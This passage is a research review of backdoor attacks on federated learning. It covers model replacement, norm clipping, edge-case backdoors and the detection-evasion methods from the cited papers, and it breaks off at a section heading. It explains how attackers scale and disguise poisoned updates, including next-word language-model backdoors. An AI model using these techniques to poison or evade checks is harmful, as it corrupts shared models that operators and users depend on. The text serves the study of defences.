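# Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning: Do Simple Defences Stop Them?

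## Federated training, backdoors and how success is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them into a new shared version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phone keyboards and photo apps, for which the useful data includes passwords and private messages that a company has good reason not to collect. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) list Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the products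 that use the method.

Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check that a client trained honestly. An attacker who controls some of the clients can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how serious this threat is. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reported that capping the size of each client's contribution and adding a little random noise largely stopped the best-known attack. Other groups responded with attacks that got past both defences. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between experiments in how many clients the attacker controls, how often those clients take part, and what counts as success.

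### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the server samples some of the available clients and sends them the current global model. A phone usually counts as available only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Each sampled client trains the model on its own data, typically for a few passes, and returns a client update, which is the difference between its trained model and the model it received. The server then averages the updates and adds the result to the global model.

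This rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. For $n$ sampled clients with equal weight it reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

where $w_t$ is the list of all the global model's parameters at round $t$, $\Delta_i$ is the update from client $i$, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. With $\eta = 1$ the new global model is exactly the average of the clients' models. A smaller $\eta$ moves the global model only part of the way there. One client among 30 therefore contributes a thirtieth of the change, which is why some attackers multiply their update before sending it.

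McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by the number of examples it holds. An attacker can therefore gain weight by claiming a larger dataset than it has. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these attacks and defences, uses equal weights for this reason, but reports that both weighting methods appear in the literature.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks need not produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it performed better on the full training set than either of them. In federated averaging, every client in a round starts from the same global model, as in the second case.

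### What the server can see

Dishonest updates are hard to spot in federated learning partly because client data is usually non-IID. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are random draws from one common pool. Real clients differ in what they photograph, how they write and how much data they have. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts these differences into labels, features and quantity. The handwriting dataset that Sun and colleagues used is naturally non-IID because 3,383 people each supplied roughly 100 digits in their own handwriting. When a dataset has no natural division between clients, experimenters often split it at random with a setting that controls how uneven the shares are, and that setting varies from paper to paper.

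Honest updates from such clients can differ greatly. If the server rejected every unusual update, it could not learn from people with unusual data, which is much of the purpose of federated learning. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, argue that the server should by design accept local models that are inaccurate or far from the global model, and that this leaves room for malicious models to go undetected.

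The other feature is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects privacy by showing the server only the sum of the users' updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that a next-word model commonly has at least one parameter per vocabulary word that changes only if the user typed that word, so anyone who reads a single user's update can list the words that user typed.

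In their remedy, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose all arithmetic wraps round at 100, one client wants to send 5, another wants to send 8, and their mask is 61. The first sends 66. The second sends 8 − 61, which wraps round to 47. Each number looks random to the server, but 66 + 47 = 113, which wraps round to 13, the correct sum. The real protocol does this for every parameter and can still recover the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

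FedAvg needs only the sum of the updates, so secure aggregation affects its accuracy only through some rounding. It makes defence harder, though, because a server that receives only the sum cannot look for an outlying update or trace one to its sender. Even a cap on the length of each update is harder to enforce, because clients would have to prove that they had respected it without revealing the update. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient ways of doing this as still a research problem. Many defence studies assume that secure aggregation is off. Dao and colleagues, for instance, let their server inspect every update.

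### What counts as a backdoor

Bagdasaryan and colleagues supply the standard examples. In one, the attacker wants a classifier that sorts small images into ten classes to label cars with a racing stripe as birds, but to label everything else correctly, including other cars. In another, the attacker wants a keyboard to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The triggers are the stripe and the opening words. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call these semantic backdoors, and they work without anyone tampering with the input when the model is in use. In other experiments, the attacker stamps a small pattern of pixels onto the image instead. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) observes that few studies have examined natural triggers systematically, and that most of those concern ordinary centralised training.

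In untargeted poisoning, unlike a backdoor attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's accuracy for everyone or stop it from learning at all, so an operator who tests the model will notice. A backdoored model passes the same test because the test set contains few or no trigger inputs.

A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Adversarial examples require no access to training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concede that this makes pixel-pattern backdoors the weaker attack, since they require the attacker to interfere with both training and the input. Semantic backdoors, however, have the advantage of working on unaltered inputs. An attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign could make every deployed copy of the model misread the existing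 billboards, rather than having to alter hundreds of them.

### What an attack study has to fix

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data on its clients, which then train normally. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training itself and can return any update. Model poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, and Avent and colleagues conjecture that it is strictly stronger. They add that an attacker may be able to poison data on far more clients than it can fully take over, so data poisoning is not necessarily the smaller threat.

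Studies also state what fraction of clients the attacker controls, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how those clients are selected for each round. Under random sampling, the server is as likely to pick a malicious client as any other. Under a fixed-frequency rule, one malicious client takes part at set intervals. Forced presence is a still stronger assumption, in which the experimenter includes all the malicious clients in every round of the attack.

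The numbers in Sun and colleagues show how the first two rules relate. They had 3,383 clients and sampled 30 per round. If 3.3 per cent are malicious, that is 112 clients, and the average number in a round is 30 × 112 / 3,383, or about one. The chance that a round contains none of them is the number of ways to draw 30 honest clients divided by the number of ways to draw any 30:

$$\binom{3271}{30}\Big/\binom{3383}{30} \approx 0.36$$

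At least one attacker takes part in about 64 per cent of rounds, and two or more in about 26 per cent. If only 0.33 per cent of clients (11) are malicious, the average drops to about one attacker every ten rounds. More than a third of ten-round stretches then contain no attacker, which gives honest clients time to undo the damage.

The matching fixed-frequency attacks put exactly one attacker in every round or every tenth round. Sun and colleagues ran both types of attack and found that they behaved similarly, though fixed-frequency attacks were slightly more effective. They used fixed frequency for the rest of their tests, partly to favour the attacker and partly because it makes the graphs easier to read. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) still uses this approach in one of its tests, inserting one compromised client out of 200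 every ten rounds.

Fixed entry can make an attacker look smaller than it is. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) simulates next-word prediction with 8,000 devices, 10 of which take part in each round. Its weakest attacker sends one malicious update in each of 40 rounds, out of as many as 2,200. The paper describes this as poisoning about 0.2 per cent of the system, which is correct as a share of all updates. With random sampling, an attacker would need about 15 compromised devices to send 40 malicious updates, but these would be scattered over all of training. To average one per round for 40 consecutive rounds, it would need about 800 devices.

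| Study | Clients in total | Sampled per round | The attacker's presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, images | 100 | 10 | One client in one round, or a varying fraction of all clients |
| Sun and colleagues, handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 3.3% or 0.33% of clients, random or fixed frequency |
| Zhang and colleagues, next-word prediction | 8,000 | 10 | One client in each attacked round, at least 40 rounds |
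| Dao and colleagues, images | 100 | 10 | 10% of clients, mainly random sampling over 300 rounds |

Researchers must also specify how long the attack lasts. In a single-shot attack, the attacker sends malicious updates in one round and scales them up so that they survive the averaging, while a multi-shot attack spreads malicious updates over many rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found their attack more effective once the global model had nearly finished learning, because by then the honest updates mostly cancel out.

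Experiments also differ in what data the honest clients hold, and this choice is the easiest to overlook. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave only the attacker pictures with the trigger feature, so no honest client could train the model to label a car with a racing stripe as a car. They report that the attack still works when honest clients hold similar pictures, but that the backdoor fades sooner. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) focuses on inputs that are rare but possible, so honest clients seldom hold them.

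### Measuring success

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. A failed attack can still score above zero. In one test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a pixel-pattern attack that had failed completely scored 10 per cent because a tenth of the pictures were of birds, the attacker's chosen output. The test set can also come from very few original pictures. For their semantic image backdoors, they held back three pictures with the trigger feature and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them.

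ASR changes from round to round, so a single figure depends on when it is measured. Dao and colleagues report both the highest ASR in a run and the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Against one defence, the same attack peaked at 100 per cent but averaged 11.3 per cent over those last 30 rounds, so either figure alone would be misleading.

Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attack has to leave it intact to stay hidden. A defence can also reduce this accuracy, and Dao and colleagues measure the reduction by training with the defence on and no attacker present.

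Lifespan measures how long a backdoor keeps working after the attacker leaves. Honest clients go on training the model and tend to overwrite the backdoor, so one that vanishes within a few rounds may never reach users. Zhang and colleagues proposed counting the rounds until ASR falls below a threshold, which they set at 50 per cent, but their formula does not quite match their wording. If ASR in the five rounds after the attack is 80, 60, 45, 55 and 30 per cent, the wording gives round 3, the first below the threshold, while the formula gives round 4, the last above it. The gap can be much wider in practice, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw image backdoors fade after insertion and then recover. The length of the experiment also limits the lifespan that can be measured. Dao and colleagues train for 300 rounds after the attack stops, and a lifespan of 299 in their results means that the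 backdoor was still working when the experiment ended.

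## The model-replacement attack and norm clipping, 2018 to 2019

In centralised training, an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding mislabelled examples to the training set, possibly only a few. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, cite earlier work in which about 50 were enough to make a neural network misclassify a chosen input with high confidence. The same method works much less well in federated learning, because the server averages the attacker's update with many honest ones that are unlikely to push the model the same way. Many rounds may then pass before the server selects the attacker again, and honest training gradually removes the backdoor in the meantime.

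Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach. In their version, the attacker mixes backdoored examples with correctly labelled ones in every training batch, so that the model learns to tell them apart. The attacker may also change the learning rate or train for longer. They found that averaging cancelled most of the effect and that the rest soon faded from the global model. Bhagoji and colleagues ran a similar test with 10 clients, all of which took part in every round. They gave one client 1,000 mislabelled copies of a single image, in addition to its roughly 6,000 genuine images, and report that this was "completely ineffective".

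### How one update replaces the global model

Both groups got round the averaging by multiplying the malicious update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named their version model replacement, and its derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose that $n$ clients with equal weight take part in a round, that the server's learning rate is 1, and that client 1 is malicious. The server computes

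$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\Delta_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n}\Delta_i\Big)$$

The attacker has already trained a model $X$ that performs well on ordinary inputs and also contains the backdoor. It wants the next global model to be $X$. Putting $X$ on the left-hand side and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_1 = n(X - w_t) - \sum_{i=2}^{n}\Delta_i$$

The attacker cannot see the honest updates, so it cannot compute the last term. Late in training, though, these updates largely cancel out, and the attacker can treat their sum as zero. It therefore sends $n(X - w_t)$, which is the difference between its model and the global model, multiplied by the number of clients. The new global model is then

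$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\Delta_i$$

or in words, the attacker's model plus a small error.

For example, a parameter might stand at 2.0 in a round with ten clients. To move it to 2.5, the attacker sends ten times the difference, which is 5. If the nine honest updates add up to 0.2, the average of the ten updates is 0.52 and the new value is 2.52. If the attacker had sent the plain difference of 0.5, the new value would have been 2.07.

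If the server's learning rate $\eta$ is not 1, the attacker has to multiply by $n/\eta$ instead. Bagdasaryan and colleagues multiplied by 100 in both of their main experiments. In the image experiment, 10 clients took part in each round, and the server moved the global model a tenth of the way towards their average. In the text experiment, 100 clients took part in each round, and the server moved the model almost the whole way.

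*Attack of the Tails* later objected that model replacement works only when the model has nearly converged and the attacker knows details such as the number of users and the size of the datasets almost perfectly. The 2018 experiments suggest that the attacker needs less knowledge than this. Multiplying the update by less than 100 still gave a high ASR, and multiplying it by more did not ruin the model. An attacker who takes part repeatedly can also raise the factor each time and check the result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also point out that operators keep training a federated model after they deploy it, so an attacker has plenty of time to attack the model after it has converged.

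### What the attacks achieved

For images, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They picked three features found in some of its car pictures: green paint (30 pictures), a racing stripe (21) and a vertically striped background wall (12). The attacker trained its model to label these cars as birds. One malicious client in one round raised ASR to almost 100 per cent in the next global model. ASR then declined gradually, while main-task accuracy did not suffer. Plain data poisoning in a single round failed to introduce the backdoor. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, perhaps because honest clients hold more pictures that resemble green cars.

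In the text experiment, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each, and the model predicted the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000. The attacker chose the opening of a sentence and the word that should complete it. A single round was again enough to implant the backdoor. When the attacker trained for ten different sentences at once, ASR immediately reached at least 90 per cent on each, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent.

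An attacker with several clients has more chances to take part, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients and averaged ASR over 100 rounds. On images, model replacement with 1 per cent of clients did as well as data poisoning with 20 per cent. On text, 0.01 per cent of clients, or about 8 users, gave an average ASR of 50 per cent. Data poisoning needed far more clients to match this, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. The introduction gives 400, while the results section gives 2.5 per cent of clients, which would be about 2,080.

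The text result reflects how long the backdoor lasted as much as how easily it went in. With 100 clients sampled per round, the server would pick one of those 8 users only about once in 100 rounds, so an average of 50 per cent suggests that a single replacement often survived for much of the run. The model's structure helps to explain this. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, make up 94 per cent of its parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. When the trigger sentence is rare, honest clients seldom change the parameters that the backdoor depends on.

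Bhagoji and colleagues usually gave their attacker a narrower task, making the model misclassify a single chosen image. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes, the attacker tried to make the model label one particular sandal as a sneaker. The attacker controlled one client out of ten and multiplied its update by ten in every round. The model's confidence in the wrong label was 63 per cent at the second step of training, 93 per cent at the third and 99 per cent at the fourth. It rose even faster when the attacker estimated the other clients' contribution from the previous round and adjusted for it.

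The attack was less steady when the number of clients increased to 100, with ten sampled per round. The misclassification came and went because many rounds contained only honest clients, but it was present at the end of training. On a second dataset, the model had to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attack succeeded there but lowered main-task accuracy from 84.8 per cent to about 80 per cent, a drop that an operator might notice.

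Each group criticised the other's method. Bhagoji and colleagues scale up only the part of the update that serves the wrong label, and they argue that scaling the whole update is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that the rival attack needs the attacker in every round to keep its effect, does not converge on large networks, and changes the label of just one randomly picked image. The last point matters most for judging backdoors, because a model that mislabels one sandal has not learned a trigger that works on new pictures. But the sandal experiment does show that a client present in every round can steer a model almost from the start of training.

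### Malicious updates that look normal

An update that the attacker has multiplied by 100 tends to be very long. An update's length is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured it for several text backdoors, using a scaling factor of 80. The attacker had to send an update of length 53.3 to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The length was 89.5 for the rarer word "palatable" and 37.3 for the more common word "amazing". Changing the opening to the much rarer "pasta from Astoria tastes" reduced the length for "delicious" to 26.7. The attacker can therefore shorten its update by choosing an unusual trigger and a common answer.

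It can also train the model to look normal. In the method that Bagdasaryan and colleagues call constrain-and-scale, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures the model's errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would seem to the server's detector. A smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on avoiding detection. This assumes that the attacker knows what the detector looks for.

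If the server checks only the length of updates, a simpler method works better. The attacker trains freely and then scales its update up to the longest length the server will accept. It can find this limit by having one client send longer and longer updates until the server bans it. Alternatively, it can train several models of its own to estimate how long honest updates tend to be. An attacker with several clients in the same round can also divide the malicious update among them. With 5 clients out of 100 in a round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached an ASR of 50 per cent on text while keeping each update at a normal length.

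Bhagoji and colleagues considered a server that checks whether each client's model is much less accurate than the rest on ordinary data, and also compares the distances between updates. Their plain scaled attack was detected by both checks. When they added penalties for errors on ordinary data and for distance from the previous round's average honest update, the malicious model passed the accuracy check in 10 rounds out of 15. They then had the attacker alternate, taking ten training steps to look normal for every step towards the wrong label. This version avoided detection in almost every round.

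Making the malicious update look normal slowed the attack, however. Confidence in the sneaker label was 17 per cent at the second step, 34 per cent at the third and 88 per cent at the fourth, whereas the plain attack had reached 63 per cent by the second step and 93 per cent by the third. On the census data, the alternating attack kept main-task accuracy at 84 per cent, but confidence in the wrong answer reached only about 70 per cent.

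### Capping the length of an update

Norm clipping does not try to tell malicious updates from honest ones. The server sets a bound $M$ and shrinks any update longer than $M$ to exactly that length, leaving its direction unchanged:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_i\rVert / M)}$$

With $M = 3$, the server divides an update of length 60 by 20 and leaves an update of length 2 unchanged. The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists this kind of limit as one way a server can restrict any single client's influence.

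Clipping works against model replacement because it limits each update to length $M$, so one client among $n$ can move the average by at most $M/n$. With a bound of 3 and 30 clients, that is 3/30 = 0.1 per round. Suppose the attacker's model is at a distance of 2 from the global model. Without clipping, the attacker can send an update of length 60 and cover the whole distance in one round. With clipping, it would need at least 20 rounds, or 200 if it took part in only one round out of ten, even if the honest clients' updates didn't move the model. In practice, honest training moves the model back between the attacker's updates.

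This limit applies to each malicious client separately, so $k$ of them in the same round can move the average by up to $kM/n$. It also assumes that the server weights all clients equally. If the server weights them by dataset size, a client that overstates its dataset size can move the average by more than $M/n$ while keeping its update within the norm bound.

Whether clipping stops "naive" attacks depends on what "naive" means. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use the word for plain data poisoning, but it could also describe a model-replacement attack that sends one heavily scaled update without trying to hide it. Clipping removes most of a scaled update but may barely change an unscaled poisoned one, which can be no larger than an honest update. When Dao and colleagues re-tested clipping on CIFAR-10 in 2025, it cut the ASR of the scaled single-shot attack from 99.4 per cent to 0.0, but that of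 unscaled poisoning over many rounds only from 58.2 per cent to 48.9. Plain poisoning reached 58.2 per cent without clipping when the attacker had 10 per cent of the clients and 300 rounds, so dilution does not always defeat it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested clipping in their own paper, as part of a privacy-preserving training method that also adds random noise. They used the text task with 1,000 clients per round, and their attacker knew the bound and scaled its update to fit. The attack remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 5 per cent of the clients in the round, though it worked much better for some sentences than for others. For five of the ten sentences, the backdoor required a model that lay beyond a bound of 15 even before scaling. Tighter bounds and more noise could stop the attack but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text,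 so they concluded that the defence helps only when it also harms performance on the main task.

### The experiments on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion a year later. Their clients were the 3,383 writers in the EMNIST handwriting dataset. In each round, 30 sampled clients trained a small image-recognition network for five passes over their own digits, and the server used a learning rate of 1.

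The attacker picked a group of writers and tried to make the model read their 7s as 1s. It did not need the model to misread anyone else's 7s. In most tests the group had 30 writers, who had supplied about 300 images of 7s in total. People write differently, so a larger group makes the backdoor more varied. Sun and colleagues call the number of writers the number of backdoor tasks. Honest clients could hold the same 7s with the correct label, so their training worked directly against the attack. But the attacker had a sample of the general training data, which Sun and colleagues concede may be hard to obtain in practice.

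Sun and colleagues also let the attacker know the bound. An attacker who knows the bound will never exceed it, so it makes no difference whether the server discards updates that are too long or shrinks them. The attacker then has to find the best update it can within the bound. In their attack, the attacker trains on the backdoor for a while, moves its model back to within $M/30$ of the global model if it has strayed further, and repeats. At the end it multiplies the difference between its model and the global model by 30, which gives an update no longer than $M$, so the server's clipping leaves it unchanged. This is a harder test for the defence than an attacker who sends a huge update and lets the server shrink it.

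Sun and colleagues present their results as curves and print no success rates, so the findings are mostly comparative. They first compared runs in which 3.3 per cent and 0.33 per cent of clients were malicious, or about one attacker per round and one every ten rounds. They tested both the unlimited attack and the one that respects a bound, here 10. The success of both attacks depended heavily on the share of attackers, and they infer that attacks weaken once fewer than 1 per cent of clients are malicious. In a phone system with ten million clients, a size they call realistic, 1 per cent would be 100,000 compromised phones.

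This finding seems at first to conflict with the 2018 result, in which eight Reddit users were enough. Clipping cannot explain the difference, because neither the 2018 attack nor the unlimited attack of Sun and colleagues faced a defence. A more likely explanation is the data that the honest clients held. In the digit experiment, they had correctly labelled examples of the images under attack, and each round without an attacker gave them a chance to repair the model. In the text experiment, the trigger sentences were rare, and most honest updates did not change the relevant word embeddings. The two experiments also used different models and kinds of data, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

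Sun and colleagues also tried 10, 20, 30 and 50 backdoor tasks with a norm bound of 10, and found that the attack became harder as the number rose. They argue that with more tasks, a network of fixed size has more difficulty learning the varied exceptions without losing ordinary accuracy, and honest clients hold more examples that correct the errors. An attacker with a narrow aim, such as making the model misread ten people's digits, therefore has a better chance of success than one with a broad aim.

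The main test of clipping had one attacker in every round and compared bounds of 3, 5 and 10. With 30 clients, these bounds let the attacker move the average by up to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. A bound of 3 largely stopped the attack and had almost no effect on main-task accuracy. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged, which helps to explain the small effect on accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop the attack by itself.

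Sun and colleagues then kept the bound at 5 and added Gaussian noise, random values drawn from a bell curve, to every parameter. This reduced the backdoor further without hurting overall performance much. They call the combination weak differential privacy because it follows the method of differentially private training but uses much less noise than a reasonable privacy guarantee requires. They chose the amount of noise by experiment. Their text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but their graph labels it as the standard deviation. If the text is right, the standard deviation was about 0.16, more than six times the graph's figure, so anyone repeating the test has to try both.

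### How far the result reaches

The comparison between bounds is sound for this task, because the attacker, the data and the honest clients stayed the same. It shows that clipping can stop an attacker who knows the bound and adapts to it, at least when honest clients' data contradicts the backdoor. But the test used only one small network that reads ten digits. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping on text, the bounds that stopped the attack also damaged the model, which suggests that the favourable trade-off may not carry over to other tasks. Their bound of 15 cannot be compared directly with the bound of 3 used on digits, because the length of an update depends on the model and on how clients train it.

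A bound of 3 worked and a bound of 5 failed, so the margin was also narrow, and an operator has no obvious way to find the threshold. The threshold may depend on how many clients are malicious, which is information the server does not have. Two attackers in the same round, each limited to 3, can together move the average by 0.2, more than the 0.17 that a single attacker could under the bound of 5. Sun and colleagues did not test this case.

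They offer no method for choosing the bound or the amount of noise, and leave this as an open problem. Others have since tried several rules. *SparseFed* (2021) changes the bound during training on the same schedule as the learning rate. *FTA* (2023) observes that the lengths of honest updates fluctuate when training starts from scratch, which makes any fixed bound hard to set. Its server drops the longest and shortest updates in each round and uses the average length of the rest as the bound, which weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets. *SABRE-FL* (2025) uses the median length of the client updates. A median bound shortens about half of all updates, most of them honest, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues had rejected one in 2018 because it greatly reduced the accuracy of their text model. Rules that recalculate the bound from each round's updates also need information about individual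 clients, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

The conclusion depends mainly on the attacks that Sun and colleagues chose. All of them belong to the model-replacement family, and even the version that respects the bound trains a model very close to the global one and then scales up the difference. Sun and colleagues doubt that this is the best an attacker can do. An attacker might instead directly compute the most harmful update that fits within the bound, with no scaling step, or plan its updates across many rounds. They therefore claim only that norm bounding "may be a valid defense for current backdoor attacks". The following year, *Attack of the Tails* responded with an attack that also trained within the bound but targeted rare inputs, where honest clients could do little to correct the model.

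## Edge-case backdoors, 2020

In July 2020 Hongyi Wang, Kartik Sreenivasan and colleagues replied to Sun and colleagues with *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. Sun and colleagues had targeted handwritten 7s, which honest clients could also have in their data, correctly labelled. Wang and colleagues instead targeted inputs so unusual that honest clients rarely have any.

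### Choosing rare inputs

Wang and colleagues call a backdoor of this kind an edge-case backdoor. They write $P_X$ for the distribution from which inputs come, and define a set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ as a $p$-edge-case example set if

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for all } (x, y) \in D_{\text{edge}}$$

for some small $p > 0$. The definition puts no condition on the labels $y$, so the attacker can choose them freely. They built five such sets by hand.

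| Training task | Clients (sampled per round) | Edge-case inputs | Attacker's chosen output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines aircraft | "truck" |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 (30) | 7s from Ardis, a set of digits from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | People in traditional Cretan costume | A class picked at random |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 (10) | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
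| Reddit next-word prediction | 80,000 (100 in the text, 10 in the appendix) | Sentence openings about Athens, such as "People in Athens are" | An unflattering word, such as "rude" |

Wang and colleagues built the aircraft set from only 245 photographs of Southwest planes, which they downloaded from Google Images and shrank to the size of CIFAR-10 pictures. They set 49 aside for testing, then added rotated copies to get 784 training pictures and 196 test pictures. CIFAR-10 has an aeroplane class, but none of its pictures show Southwest aircraft. In the Athens task, the team tested the model on the same sentences that the attacker had trained on, so that result shows only that the model memorised them.

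To check that a candidate input is rare, the attacker runs ordinary examples through a trained network and records its last layer's outputs. The attacker then fits a mixture of bell curves to these outputs, with one curve for each class, and computes the density at the candidate's output. The Ardis digits had a much lower density than digits from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

In the published reviews of *Attack of the Tails*, one reviewer objected that almost any foreign images would pass this check and that the construction of the set was loosely defined. The formula is also too broad. Wang and colleagues exclude $p = 0$ because inputs wholly outside the distribution are easier to detect than rare ones inside it. But an input with probability zero satisfies $P_X(x) \le p$ for every positive $p$, so the definition still includes inputs wholly outside the distribution.

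Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, later built an attack that uses out-of-distribution inputs as both the poisoned examples and the trigger. Since a federated server cannot screen the training inputs, their defence looks for the inputs' effect on the running averages kept by batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. They report that this exposes the malicious updates. The defence needs a network with these layers, which Wang and colleagues had removed from their CIFAR-10 network.

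Edge cases are close to the semantic backdoors of 2018, such as cars with racing stripes, and the same reviewer asked how they differ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also made sure that only the attacker had pictures with the trigger feature, but they did so by withholding pictures in the dataset from honest clients. Wang and colleagues chose inputs that the dataset lacked, which makes it more plausible that honest clients would not hold them.

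### Three ways to insert the backdoor

The weakest of the three attackers can only poison data. It mixes mislabelled edge-case examples with correctly labelled ordinary ones, then trains exactly as an honest client would. Wang and colleagues found that the attack was weak with too few edge-case examples and worked well when they made up more than half of the attacker's data. But using only edge cases also did poorly in the main CIFAR-10 test, and it produced longer updates.

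The second attacker controls its own training and uses projected gradient descent (PGD). It trains on the same kind of mixture but, like the attacker in the 2019 digit experiments, repeatedly pulls its model back to within a set distance of the global model, so that clipping leaves the update unchanged. The July 2020 version of *Attack of the Tails* notes that pulling the model back every ten training steps worked better than doing so after every step.

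The third attacker combines PGD with model replacement. The server in these experiments weights clients by dataset size, so the attacker multiplies its update by $n_S/n_i$, where $n_S$ is the number of examples held by all clients in the round and $n_i$ is the number the attacker holds. It has to train within a much smaller distance so that the scaled update stays within the norm bound. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 2, and Wang and colleagues used a training distance of 2 without scaling and 0.1 with it. This is essentially the norm-bounded attack that Sun and colleagues tested, applied to rarer inputs.

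### Small shifts that add up

Norm clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round, but not the total over many rounds. With $M = 3$ and $n = 30$, one attacker can move the average by up to 0.1 per round, or up to 30 over 300 rounds. The attacker reaches this maximum only if it takes part in every round, it always pushes in the same direction, and nothing offsets its updates. If it takes part in one round out of ten, the maximum is 3.

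The outcome then depends on how much of the shift honest clients undo. As a rough model, let $b_t$ be the distance that the global model has moved towards the backdoor by round $t$, and suppose that honest training removes a fraction $r$ of it in every round:

$$b_{t+1} = (1 - r)\,b_t + \frac{M}{n}$$

If honest clients hold many correctly labelled examples and $r$ is 0.1, the distance levels off at 1, however long the attack lasts. If they hold hardly any and $r$ is 0.001, the distance reaches about 26 after 300 rounds. Real training doesn't follow such a simple rule, but this explains how the same norm bound could stop an attack on common inputs and fail to stop one on rare inputs.

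Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, tested this explanation by attacking rare and common inputs under the same bound. The rare inputs were the Southwest aircraft and 7s written in the European style, and the common ones were green cars and ordinary 7s. The server set the bound at 1.5 times the median length of the client updates. One client, out of 30 for digits and 40 for CIFAR-10, was malicious and took part in every round. ASR on the rare inputs reached 50 per cent after 75 rounds for digits and 500 rounds for CIFAR-10, but stayed below 10 per cent on the common inputs throughout training.

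They also tested an attack with a single malicious round. Without a norm bound, the backdoor on common inputs almost disappeared within a few rounds, while the one on European 7s lasted at least 200. With the bound, the single-round attack failed even on rare inputs. Clipping therefore still helps the defender by forcing an attacker to take part repeatedly.

Lycklama and colleagues attribute the result to memorisation. To perform well for people with unusual data, a model has to learn from a handful of examples, and the attacker exploits this ability. In fewer than 100 rounds, their model learned to give the attacker's label to images of random noise almost perfectly. Adding a pixel pattern to ordinary images made them much easier to attack, which suggests that an artificial trigger can make any input rare. This partly answers a reviewer who had wanted Wang and colleagues to compare edge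 cases with pixel triggers.

### Results against five defences

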